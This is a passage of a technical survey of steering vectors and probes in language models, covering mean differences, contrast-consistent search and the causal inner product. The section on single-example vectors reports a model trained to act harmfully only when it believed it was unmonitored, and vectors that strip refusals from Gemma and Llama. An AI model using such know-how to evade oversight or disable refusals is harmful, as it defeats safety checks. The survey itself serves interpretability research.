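The outlier pulls the principal component further than it pulls the mean, because the component depends on squared lengths. The last row is wrong even without the outlier, because subtracting the mean removes what the pairs have in common, which here is the concept, and leaves only how they differ. Im and Li make the same point with the extreme case where every difference is the same vector. The mean then recovers that vector exactly, while the centred differences have no variation and so no principal component.

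### A classifier's weights

Logistic regression treats the members of the pairs as separate labelled examples. It models the probability that an activation h is positive as

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and uses w as the direction. If training starts from zero, every example begins with a probability of one half, and the first step moves w in proportion to d̄. Later steps depend more on the examples that the classifier still gets wrong or nearly wrong, so w can turn away from the mean difference.

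Linear discriminant analysis, another classifier, has a formula that makes this turn visible. Its direction is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ d̄,

where Σ_W is a matrix recording how widely the activations spread around the average of their own class. Suppose that d̄ = (2, 2), and that the within-class variance is 1 for the first number and 4 for the second. Then w = (2, 0.5), which relies mostly on the less noisy number. If the spread were the same in every direction, w would be parallel to d̄.

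Both classifiers require many examples relative to the number of dimensions in the activations. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted them to 500 pairs per behaviour, or 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With so few examples, some linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights or stop training early, and the direction depends partly on that choice.

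Im and Li compared steering vectors made with these methods in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. They applied each vector at layer 13 and chose its strength using separate questions. The mean of the differences did best on all seven behaviours. On average, the model gave the target answer a probability of about 71% with the mean, 56% with a classifier's weights and 53% with the first principal component of the differences. For accepting correction, the principal component was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two classes, as in the last row of the table above.

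The classifier's poor result is harder to interpret because some of the gap may come from vector length. For accepting correction, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean's but was much shorter, and Im and Li multiplied the vectors by at most 3. When the model wrote free-form answers, the classifier's vector beat the mean's on three of the seven behaviours.

Principal components can also work well when the concept is the main thing that varies. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering in image models, found that they gave the best steering when the target was an artificial corruption such as added noise. Few concepts in ordinary text are likely to dominate the variation that much.

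### Contrast-consistent search

The methods so far require labels showing which member of each pair is positive. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without these labels. Each pair consists of a question answered "Yes" (x⁺) and the same question answered "No" (x⁻). One of the answers must be true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

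CCS first normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" member and the average "No" activation from each "No" member. Otherwise a probe could simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a probe of the same form as logistic regression, which assigns each statement a probability p of being true, to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

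The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so the researcher still needs another way to decide which end of the direction means true.

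The normalisation removes exactly the vector that contrastive activation addition keeps. Suppose that

dᵢ = a + tᵢv + nᵢ,

where a is the effect of saying "Yes" instead of "No", v is the effect of truth, nᵢ is noise, and tᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is the true answer and −1 if it is false. If half of the true answers are "Yes", the mean difference is close to a, and truth appears only in the variation around it. This is a case in which a principal component with the mean subtracted is a sensible choice.

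CCS assumes that few properties other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) disputes this. If each question also mentions what the user believes, exactly one of the two answers agrees with the user, so a probe that gives 1 to that answer and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, as a probe for truth does. A probe can also reach zero loss using any yes-or-no property of the question, however trivial. For example, let g be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g has a loss of zero. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from these other properties, and which one CCS finds will depend on which is most prominent in the activations.

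*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge. It sorts the pairs into clusters with similar activations and normalises each cluster separately. If one cluster contains only questions that mention an animal, that property has the same effect throughout the cluster, so subtraction removes it. This works only if the clusters separate the pairs by the unwanted property. Subtraction would also remove the effect of truth from a cluster in which "Yes" was always the true answer.

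Scott Emmons argued in a 2023 post, cited in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), that the contrast pairs drive the performance of CCS. If so, replacing the loss with a principal component would change little. It would not answer the objection that the probe may track something other than truth, since a principal component also follows whatever varies most. A more direct check is to score the probe on some questions with known answers, chosen so that truth and the suspected alternative disagree. This gives up part of the original aim of finding out what a model knows without relying on human labels.

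### How quickly the mean settles

Braun measured how many pairs it takes to estimate the mean reliably, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

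These figures are somewhat inflated because each subset is part of the reference. Even if the differences were pure noise, the expected similarity between a subset of 150 and the full 500 would be about √(150/500), or 0.55. The observed values are far above that.

The speed depends on how well the differences agree. Let c be the average cosine similarity between two differences from the same dataset. If the differences have equal lengths and their disagreements are independent, the mean of n differences has a cosine similarity of about

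1 / √(1 + (1 − c)/(cn))

with the mean of an unlimited number. When c is 0.5, 15 pairs give 0.97. When c is 0.1, 15 pairs give 0.79 and it takes 100 to reach 0.96. Braun's results fit this pattern, since the datasets that were easiest to steer, whose differences also agreed most, settled fastest.

The mean can settle after a few pairs and still depend heavily on their format. Braun also tried prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer letter attached. For most datasets, ten such pairs gave a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full set. Similar instructions in every pair probably account for some of this agreement, as a constant difference in length would. But vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86, although they steered about equally well on average.

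### Removing outliers

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, tested several ways of handling pairs that are inconsistent with the rest. They studied 20 concepts, such as humour, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Combining each pair with each question gave 500 differences. Another model scored the steered text out of 100 for how strongly it showed the concept and how coherent it was.

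Scaling every difference to length 1 helped in one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B, where it raised the scores of 12 of the 20 concepts and lowered none by more than a point. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were about ten times as long as the others. The measure that predicted these gains did not predict the effect of scaling in the other two models, whose differences varied less in length.

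Deleting pairs had mixed results. One method kept only the largest group of instruction pairs whose average directions had cosine similarities above 0.7. This raised the best score for a tendency to make up facts by 3.2 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 3 27B, with the layer and strength held fixed, it lowered the score for the same concept by 1.3 points. In a separate test of eight concepts, dropping the most inconsistent instruction pair lowered the score by 0.7 points on average. A pair that looks like an outlier may be a mistake, but it may also be the only one that shows the concept in a certain context.

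Robertson and colleagues also averaged the differences for each question, subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component of what remained. The score fell by 18.8 points on average, and the new vector was nearly at right angles to the ordinary mean. This is the same failure as in the last row of the table of angles, but on real data.

### Vectors from a single example

A single difference is a noisy estimate, but a vector can also be learned from one example without a contrast pair. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that starts with one prompt and a target response, then adjusts v by gradient descent so that adding it makes that response as likely or as unlikely as possible.

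One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the vector switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well, and subtracting it produced the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where the model had behaved badly. The test's creators had tried contrastive activation addition using only prompts on which the model behaved well, and their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

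When a steering vector is built from a single example, the choice of example matters a great deal. Of 24 such vectors tested for stopping Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of requests, but only three exceeded 70%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single vector reached 93.1% after the researchers adjusted it on a handful of other prompts. One example can therefore be enough to produce a vector that generalises, but finding a good vector takes further examples.

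### Testing whether one direction is enough

Every method above returns a vector, even if the concept has no single direction. The most direct test of whether it has one is the agreement c, the average cosine similarity between the pairs' difference vectors. In the invented example, the three similarities are 0.60, 0.75 and −0.08, so c is 0.42. Unlike the mean difference, c depends on how the texts are paired.

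Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a set of tests that can lead a researcher to reject the idea of a single direction. One is the share of variation along the first component, with the mean kept:

R² = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …),

where the λs are the eigenvalues, in descending order. In the invented example this is 32/39, or 82%. Without the outlier it is 80%, although the component has turned by 63°. A high share therefore shows that the differences lie close to some line, but not that the line represents the concept. The share also ignores sign. If half of the differences were (2, 0) and the other half (−2, 0), it would be 100%, yet the mean would be zero. A low share needs a baseline too, since thirty random differences in 4,096 dimensions would give about 4%.

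Checking pairs individually is more informative. For a component u of length 1, Sood's reconstruction error for pair i is

|dᵢ − (u·dᵢ)u| / |dᵢ|.

With u along (1, 2), the errors in the example are 60%, 100% and 8%, so the component captures almost all of the outlier and none of pair 2. Sood also recommends comparing the directions from two random halves of the pairs to check whether the estimate is stable, then comparing those from different templates or subjects to check whether the direction changes with context. Projections onto the direction should correlate with independent ratings of the concept, but not with length or sentiment.

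Robertson and colleagues separated two sources of disagreement in their data by comparing differences that shared a question with differences that did not. If differences agree within questions but not between them, better-worded instructions won't help, because the direction depends on the question. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the disagreement, the instruction pair for 16%, and combinations of the two for the other 42%. These shares don't show how large the disagreement is compared with what the differences have in common.

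A direction can be useful even when the differences between paired sentences don't fully agree. In Gemma 3 27B, the best score found for each concept ranged from 74 to 93 out of 100. Robertson and colleagues argue that a single vector often seems to fail because researchers test it at the wrong layer or strength. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. However, restricting the search noticeably lowered the score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, so low agreement at a layer doesn't prove that steering there will fail.

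## Why one set of pairs should yield both a probe and a steering vector

Park and colleagues prove that one set of pairs can yield both a probe and a steering vector, at least for the vectors from which a model predicts its next token. Their proof gives a separate vector for each use, because a vector that detects a concept may have side effects when used to change it. It also gives a matrix that turns one vector into the other.

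### A probe from word pairs

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the context and affects the next word. For example, the context "Long live the" makes a royal word likely but leaves the ruler's sex open. They assume each concept has two values, in a fixed order such as male to female, and that the next word reveals the concept's value.

Let W be the concept of sex. W has a word direction γ_W (the "unembedding representation") if, for every pair of words that differ only in W, the difference between their unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. The multiple must be positive because the difference from "queen" to "king" points in the opposite direction to the difference from "king" to "queen".

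The measurement theorem follows in one line. For any context x,

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W,

where α is positive. The first step holds because the two probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. The second step is the definition of γ_W. The number α may differ between the English pair and the French pair "roi" and "reine", but the direction is the same, so γ_W works as a linear probe for both. Unlike a trained probe, it should not absorb attributes that merely tend to accompany the concept.

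The theorem concerns the next word and does not cover whether the text before it is about a man or a woman. The next word can differ from that text in gender. After "The king kissed his", the next word is probably female, although the text so far is about a man.

### A steering vector from sentence pairs

The second half of the theory uses pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A pair x₀ and x₁ qualifies if x₁ makes a female next word more likely and if

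P(Z | W, x₁) = P(Z | W, x₀)

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. If the next word refers to a woman, for example, it must be as likely to be French after one context as after the other. The concept has a context direction λ_W (the "embedding representation") if λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) is a positive multiple of λ_W for every qualifying pair.

By the measurement theorem, going from x₀ to x₁ changes the log-odds for Z by a multiple of λ_W·γ_Z. These log-odds must stay the same while the log-odds for W rise, so

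λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

The intervention theorem follows directly. Adding c times λ_W to any context embedding raises the log-odds for W in proportion to c and does not change the log-odds for any concept separable from W.

A word direction usually fails the second condition. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers and its vocabulary has four words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The word direction for sex is (1, 0) in both languages, and the word direction for language, Z, is (1, 1) for both sexes. If the context embedding is (−1, 0), the log-odds for each concept are −1, so the model gives "king" a higher probability than "queen" or "roi".

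| Vector added to the context | Chance of "queen" over "king" | Chance of "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| (1, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| (1, −1) | 50% | 27% |

Adding the word direction for sex, (1, 0), also makes French more likely, because (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on sex but doesn't affect language, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0. The right probe for sex is therefore (1, 0), and the right steering vector is (1, −1), at 45° to the probe.

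### Why training leaves the angles open

The side effect arises because the word directions for sex and language are not at right angles. But the angle between them depends on the coordinates, and training does not determine these. Suppose that someone multiplies every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context embedding by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse. Then

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ,

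so every probability stays the same. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the two versions.

In the example, we can replace each word vector (a, b) with (a − b, b), and each context embedding (a, b) with (a, a + b). The four words move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context moves to (−1, −1), and every logit stays the same. The directions for sex and language, which had a cosine similarity of 0.71, are now at right angles. The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which is also the word direction for sex, so in these coordinates a single vector can serve as both a probe and a steering vector.

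Some linear properties survive such changes. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, compare models that assign identical next-token probabilities. Earlier work had shown that an invertible linear map connects two such models if they have the same number of dimensions and their vectors span the whole space. Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements and find that only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products need to correspond. They prove that, under certain conditions, several linear properties hold either in all of these models or in none.

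The part of a context embedding that doesn't affect its dot products with the unembedding vectors can vary freely. For example, if the third entry of every unembedding vector were zero, the third entry of a context embedding would never affect the output. A trained probe could still find a concept in that entry, but steering by changing it would do nothing.

### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary one is the dot product. Park and colleagues replace it with u·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. They call this a causal inner product if

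γ_W·Mγ_Z = 0

for all causally separable concepts W and Z. Their central theorem is that any such M turns word directions into context directions:

λ_W = Mγ_W, up to a positive multiple.

A steering vector must have a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with every separable γ_Z. Mγ_W meets both conditions, and with enough separable concepts, it is the only direction that does. In d dimensions, this requires d − 1 other concepts whose word directions, together with γ_W, span the space. For the LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues studied, that would be 4,095 concepts for each W, but they examined 27 in total.

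In the example, M is

[1 −1]
[−1 2]

M turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), the steering vector for sex found above. It also turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The dot products of (0, 1) with the two word directions are 0 and 1, so adding it makes French more likely without affecting sex. The inverse of M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and it turns the steering vector (1, −1) back into the probe (1, 0).

So researchers can start with either kind of pair. Word pairs give a probe, which M converts into a steering vector, and sentence pairs give a steering vector, which the inverse of M converts into a probe. This theory fully justifies using the same vector for both purposes only if M merely rescales it.

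### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

Finding M directly from its definition would require the word directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if W and Z are separable, the scores λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ of a token picked at random from the vocabulary are independent (uncorrelated is enough). For instance, knowing that a random word is French barely helps you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Every token counts equally, however common it is, so the assumption could hold even if most French texts were about men.

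Let G be the matrix whose columns are the word directions of d mutually separable concepts that span the space, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product. Under the assumption,

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. In the example, G has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so GGᵀ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse is the matrix M above. The covariance matrix of the four words has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse is exactly 4M.

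The result depends on the vocabulary being balanced. Without "reine", the only French word left would be male, so sex and language would be correlated. The inverse covariance would then turn (1, 0) into a multiple of (2, −1), which raises the log-odds for French half as much as those for female.

The assumption still leaves D undetermined. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d concepts orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints, which leaves d free parameters. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them, so they set D to the identity matrix, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

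This choice has a limited effect on steering. In the example, a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5) would also work. It turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) and (1, 1) into (0, 4), so only the length of one steering vector changes. The choice does affect the angles between concepts that are not separable, such as English to French and English to Russian.

### Experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital letters, sex and pairs of languages. For each concept, they used 4 to 63 word pairs and estimated the word direction by averaging the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors across the pairs.

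They first checked whether the differences between the two words in each of a concept's pairs point in a similar direction. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the held-out pair's difference onto it, using the causal inner product. As a baseline, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences from the real pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", possibly because parts relate to wholes in too many ways.

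This agreement is notable because tokens are a noisy source of word meanings. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so the word has no single vector and Park and colleagues could not use it. The French words "bas" (down) and "est" (east) each have their own token, but those tokens also appear in "basalt" and "estuary".

Most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to one another under the causal inner product, but those for related concepts overlapped. The verb concepts formed one group and the language pairs another. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

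The Wikipedia test described earlier also fits the measurement theorem. Each passage stopped just before a chosen word, such as "musique" or "música", and the theorem concerns the language of that word. But the passage was in the same language, so this test cannot separate the effect of the word's language from that of the passage's language.

For steering, they multiplied each word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to the context embeddings of 15 phrases that the model would complete with "king". The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but had little effect on the log-odds of "King" over "king". A French-to-Spanish vector had little effect on either. "Queen" did not always become the most likely next word. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", it was the most likely at a steering strength of 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually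 a", the most likely word at strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

The results for log-odds say less about contexts than the number of phrases suggests. Adding α times a vector v changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by

α v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

and the context does not appear in this formula. All 15 phrases must therefore show the same change. The experiment in effect measures angles between word directions again, under the causal inner product. The rankings do depend on the context, and they show that the vector favours female words in general as well as "queen".

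### Why ordinary angles sometimes work

Training does not determine the ordinary inner product, but it still worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under ordinary cosine similarity. But the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and the English-to-French direction hardly overlapped with those for other language pairs. The causal inner product reduced both problems. In Google's Gemma-2B, ordinary cosine similarity reflected meaning poorly, while the causal inner product still reflected it well.

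*Toward a Flexible Framework* found that in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat models, the singular values of the centred token matrix, which measure its spread in different directions, lay in a narrow range. This may help explain LLaMA-2's behaviour. If the spread were exactly equal in every direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹ would only rescale vectors, and the same direction could serve as both a probe and a steering vector.

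Training may also align word and context directions. Jiang and colleagues study this in their simplified model of language, in which a context determines some hidden concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal, but not their sex. They identify two sources of linear structure.

One condition is that, whenever the context leaves sex open, the log-odds of female over male are the same for every pair of words. Let Δ₁ be the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king", and Δ₂ the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". Then λ·Δ₁ = λ·Δ₂ for the vector λ of each such context, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ can differ only in directions orthogonal to every such λ. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but that is a strong assumption for real language.

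The other source is gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept, which requires a very large gap between two logits. In the simplified problem, training reduces

exp(−Δ·λ₁) + exp(Δ·λ₀)

for every word difference Δ, where λ₁ and λ₀ are the embeddings of a context that requires a female word and one that requires a male word. Each Δ faces the same classification problem with the same two contexts. Gradient descent is known to approach the direction that separates them by the widest margin, so all the differences end up parallel. In a further theorem, Jiang and colleagues train words and contexts together, starting from mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length, and prove that the word and context directions for a concept also become parallel.

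In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between word and context directions was between 0.97 and 0.99. These simulations used as many dimensions as concepts, whereas a real model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. Representations were still reasonably linear in additional simulations with fewer dimensions. The theory makes it plausible that one vector can often work for both probing and steering, but results from Gemma-2B show that ordinary geometry cannot be assumed.

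### The whitening objection

Measuring angles with Cov(γ)⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, or transforming them so they vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost all directions nearly orthogonal, whether or not they represent separable concepts. In n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Categories of unrelated words produced the same geometry as real ones, and so did random unembedding vectors.

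This weakens the evidence from the near-right angles between the 27 concepts. It also weakens the steering result for "King", because a random vector would probably leave the log-odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged too.

The agreement between pairs for the same concept is much harder to explain this way. In the extreme case where a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens and its unembedding vectors are linearly independent, whitening makes the difference between any two words orthogonal to the difference between any other two. For example, "queen" minus "king" is then orthogonal to "woman" minus "man". If anything, whitening hides the agreement within a concept, so the leave-one-out results remain good evidence for shared directions.

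The objection has more force against the extension to concepts without opposites. In that work by Park and colleagues, the vector for "is an animal", ℓ_animal, should have a positive dot product with the whitened vectors of animal words and a dot product of zero with the others. The direction between two values, such as mammal and bird, is the difference between their vectors. A category with several values forms a polytope, a shape with a corner for each value. For nested concepts, the theory predicts that

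ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0,

so moving from "animal" to "mammal" should not make a word any more of an animal. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes and right angles.

A member of the team described new baselines in a comment replying to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. One baseline replaced the parent concept, such as "animal", with a random one, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues note that this would happen anyway, because if the random parent's vector r is nearly orthogonal to ℓ_mammal, then (ℓ_mammal − r)·r is about −|r|², which is not zero.

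Another baseline shuffled the word vectors, so that each concept consisted of random words, but kept every child concept's words inside its parent's set. The right angles remained, which suggests that shared words can produce them without shared meaning. The most informative test split the data used to estimate each vector, so that parent and child no longer shared words. Only the unshuffled vectors then kept their right angles. Meaning therefore seems to contribute to the geometry of hierarchies, but this test did not cover the 27 directions from word pairs.

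The critics also argued that the vectors for joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, and that steering both ways would be impossible if they were orthogonal. Park's team replied that the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.22, and that they need not be opposites because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. Steering both ways seems possible even if the vectors are orthogonal, because their difference runs from sadness to joy and a researcher can add or subtract it.

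### Probes and steering vectors under a change of coordinates

The problem of coordinates also arises before the final layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a direction is incomplete until it specifies which transformations should leave it true. A steering vector v is a displacement between activations, so if every activation h becomes Ah, v becomes Av. A probe w is also a list of d numbers, but it must become A⁻ᵀw to keep the same scores.

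No rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible transformation of the activations, except the trivial rule that maps every probe to zero. For a linear rule F, doubling all the activations is enough to prove this. Steering vectors then double and each probe w halves, so consistency requires F(w/2) = 2F(w). But linearity requires F(w/2) = F(w)/2, so F(w) must be zero.

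An inner product supplies the missing information, provided it changes along with the coordinates, as the inverse covariance does. In the second version of the four-word example, the words lie at the corners of a square and their covariance matrix is a quarter of the identity. Its inverse turns the probe (1, 0) into (4, 0), which points along the correct steering vector in those coordinates. Using the probe unchanged as a steering vector would work in this version but fail in the original one.

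Taking the difference of means requires no inner product, but finding principal components does, because stretching the coordinates changes which direction varies most. Yao and colleagues also discuss a study by Arditi and colleagues of a direction for refusing requests. The effect of adding that vector depends on its length, whereas the effect of removing the part of an activation along it depends only on its line. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about the "same" direction.

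Multiplying an attention head's queries (one set of internal vectors) by an invertible matrix, and its keys (another set) by the transposed inverse of that matrix, can change the cosine similarities between queries but leaves the model's output unchanged. Those similarities therefore have no fixed meaning. The same operation does not alter the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosine similarities measured there.

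### From single words to sentences

The theory's conditions on sentence pairs are stricter than they look, because they concern the model's predictions. If a model associates queens with the past, changing "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," might make a past-tense word more likely. The pair would then fail the conditions, even though only the pronoun changed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that suitable pairs are hard to find, so they built their steering vectors from words.

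The two words in a pair can differ in more than one way, although the definition assumes that a pair belongs to only one concept. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in sex, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether sentence pairs and word pairs give related directions. They sampled 150 translated passages for each of four language pairs, discarded those with fewer than 20 or more than 150 tokens, and averaged the differences between LLaMA-2's context embeddings. They compared each average with the word directions for the 27 concepts. The French–Spanish sentence direction was most similar to word directions for related language concepts, although the similarities were well below those in the simulations. A context direction should have a nonzero dot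 product with its matching word direction in any coordinates, but the size of the cosine similarity depends on the coordinates used. The ranking is therefore suggestive evidence for the theory, while the exact similarities are less informative.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* removes the need for single-word pairs. Its method, SAND, defines a concept as a direction in an imagined "canonical" space, and treats the differences between contrasting prompts as noisy samples of that direction. Let Ψ be the matrix that maps activations into this space. Each difference dᵢ becomes a vector lᵢ of length 1, and the probability of observing it is proportional to

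exp(κ μ·lᵢ),

where μ is the true direction and κ measures how tightly the samples cluster around it. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a standard model for random directions. The likelihood is highest when μ points along the sum of the lᵢ. Mapped back to the activations, the estimate is

v ∝ Σ dᵢ / |Ψdᵢ|.

If Ψ is the identity, this is the mean of the differences after each is scaled to length 1. If Ψ is Cov(γ)^(1/2), following the causal inner product, only the weight of each pair changes. The two versions pointed in very similar directions in LLaMA-2 chat models, and both were close to the ordinary mean difference.

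SAND also passed a version of the "king" test in LLaMA-2. Its vectors, computed from context activations for single words, shifted the final layer towards "queen" or "King" as intended. Vectors from principal components moved the model the wrong way in both cases, which a reversed sign could explain. The French-to-Spanish component also made capital letters more likely, and changing its sign would not fix that.

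The SAND directions usually made slightly better probes than principal components. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers, their accuracy averaged 62.3% across three model sizes, compared with 60.7% for principal components. Among the five other benchmarks with usable results, the largest average gain was on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, where accuracy rose from 59.2% to 64.2%.

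This flexibility has drawbacks. Like the ordinary mean, SAND keeps any confound shared by every pair, and nothing in it requires separable concepts to stay unchanged. It also uses the same vector for reading and steering, without the conversion that Park and colleagues' theory requires.

Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems and the extension to concepts without opposites cover only the final layer, where the model takes the dot product of the context embedding and the unembedding vectors. A vector added earlier passes through more attention and feed-forward steps, which can change its direction or spread its effect to other concepts. Most researchers who work with sentence pairs steer at those earlier layers, so they have to test whether one vector can both detect and control a concept there.

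## Directions from pairs compared with probes trained on labelled examples

A researcher can avoid the work of writing good pairs by training a probe on the activations of texts that already have labels, such as news reports about men and about women. But the probe may use any attribute that helps to predict the label. With true counterfactual pairs, attributes that the pairs hold fixed contribute nothing to the mean difference.

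### An attribute that accompanies the label

Suppose a concept moves an activation by one unit along axis 1, and an off-target attribute, such as a formal tone, moves it by one unit along axis 2. In the labelled data, 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones are formal. The class averages are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). In a counterfactual pair both texts have the same tone, so every difference is (1, 0), and the mean difference is also (1, 0).

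Suppose the correlation reverses in new text, where 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives are formal. The class means then differ by (1, −0.6). If we don't scale the vectors to length 1, the gap between the class means along (1, 0.6) falls from 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 in the training data to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, while the gap along (1, 0) stays at 1.

The smaller gap still has the right sign, but a more prominent attribute can change the sign. If formality moved axis 2 by two units, the difference of means would be (1, 1.2). A formal negative example would then score 2.4 and an informal positive one only 1. The AUROC for the difference of means would be 0.96 in the training data and 0.36 after the reversal, while the direction from pairs would have an AUROC of 1 on both.

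If someone has labelled the tone of each text, unmatched data can give the same direction as pairs. The researcher computes the difference of means separately for formal and informal texts, and both differences are (1, 0). This works only for attributes she knows about. Pairs that keep the rest of the text word for word also hold constant the attributes nobody thought to label, but they can't remove the effect of an attribute that changes along with the concept in every pair.

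*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied simple true and false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models and found that the correlation between truth and text probability can reverse. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. When "not" was inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text were accurate on some sets of true and false statements, but did worse than chance where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

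Training on statements together with their negations improved accuracy on other datasets. In the example's terms, one set gives the direction (1, 0.6), the other gives (1, −0.6), and their average is (1, 0). For the city sentences, most of the gain was on other negated statements, so exposure to the word "not" in training may explain it. But adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to training data of the form "x is larger than y" also improved accuracy, even though most of the test sentences resembled neither form.

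A classifier can rely on features that often accompany a concept but aren't necessary to it. A high score on held-out examples won't reveal this, since the correlation holds there too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) looks for such features by collecting 50 negative examples that a classifier wrongly labels as positive and using them to train a second vector. Comparing this vector with the classifier's own showed that classifiers with high accuracy often relied heavily on these features.

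### What a classifier does with the covariance

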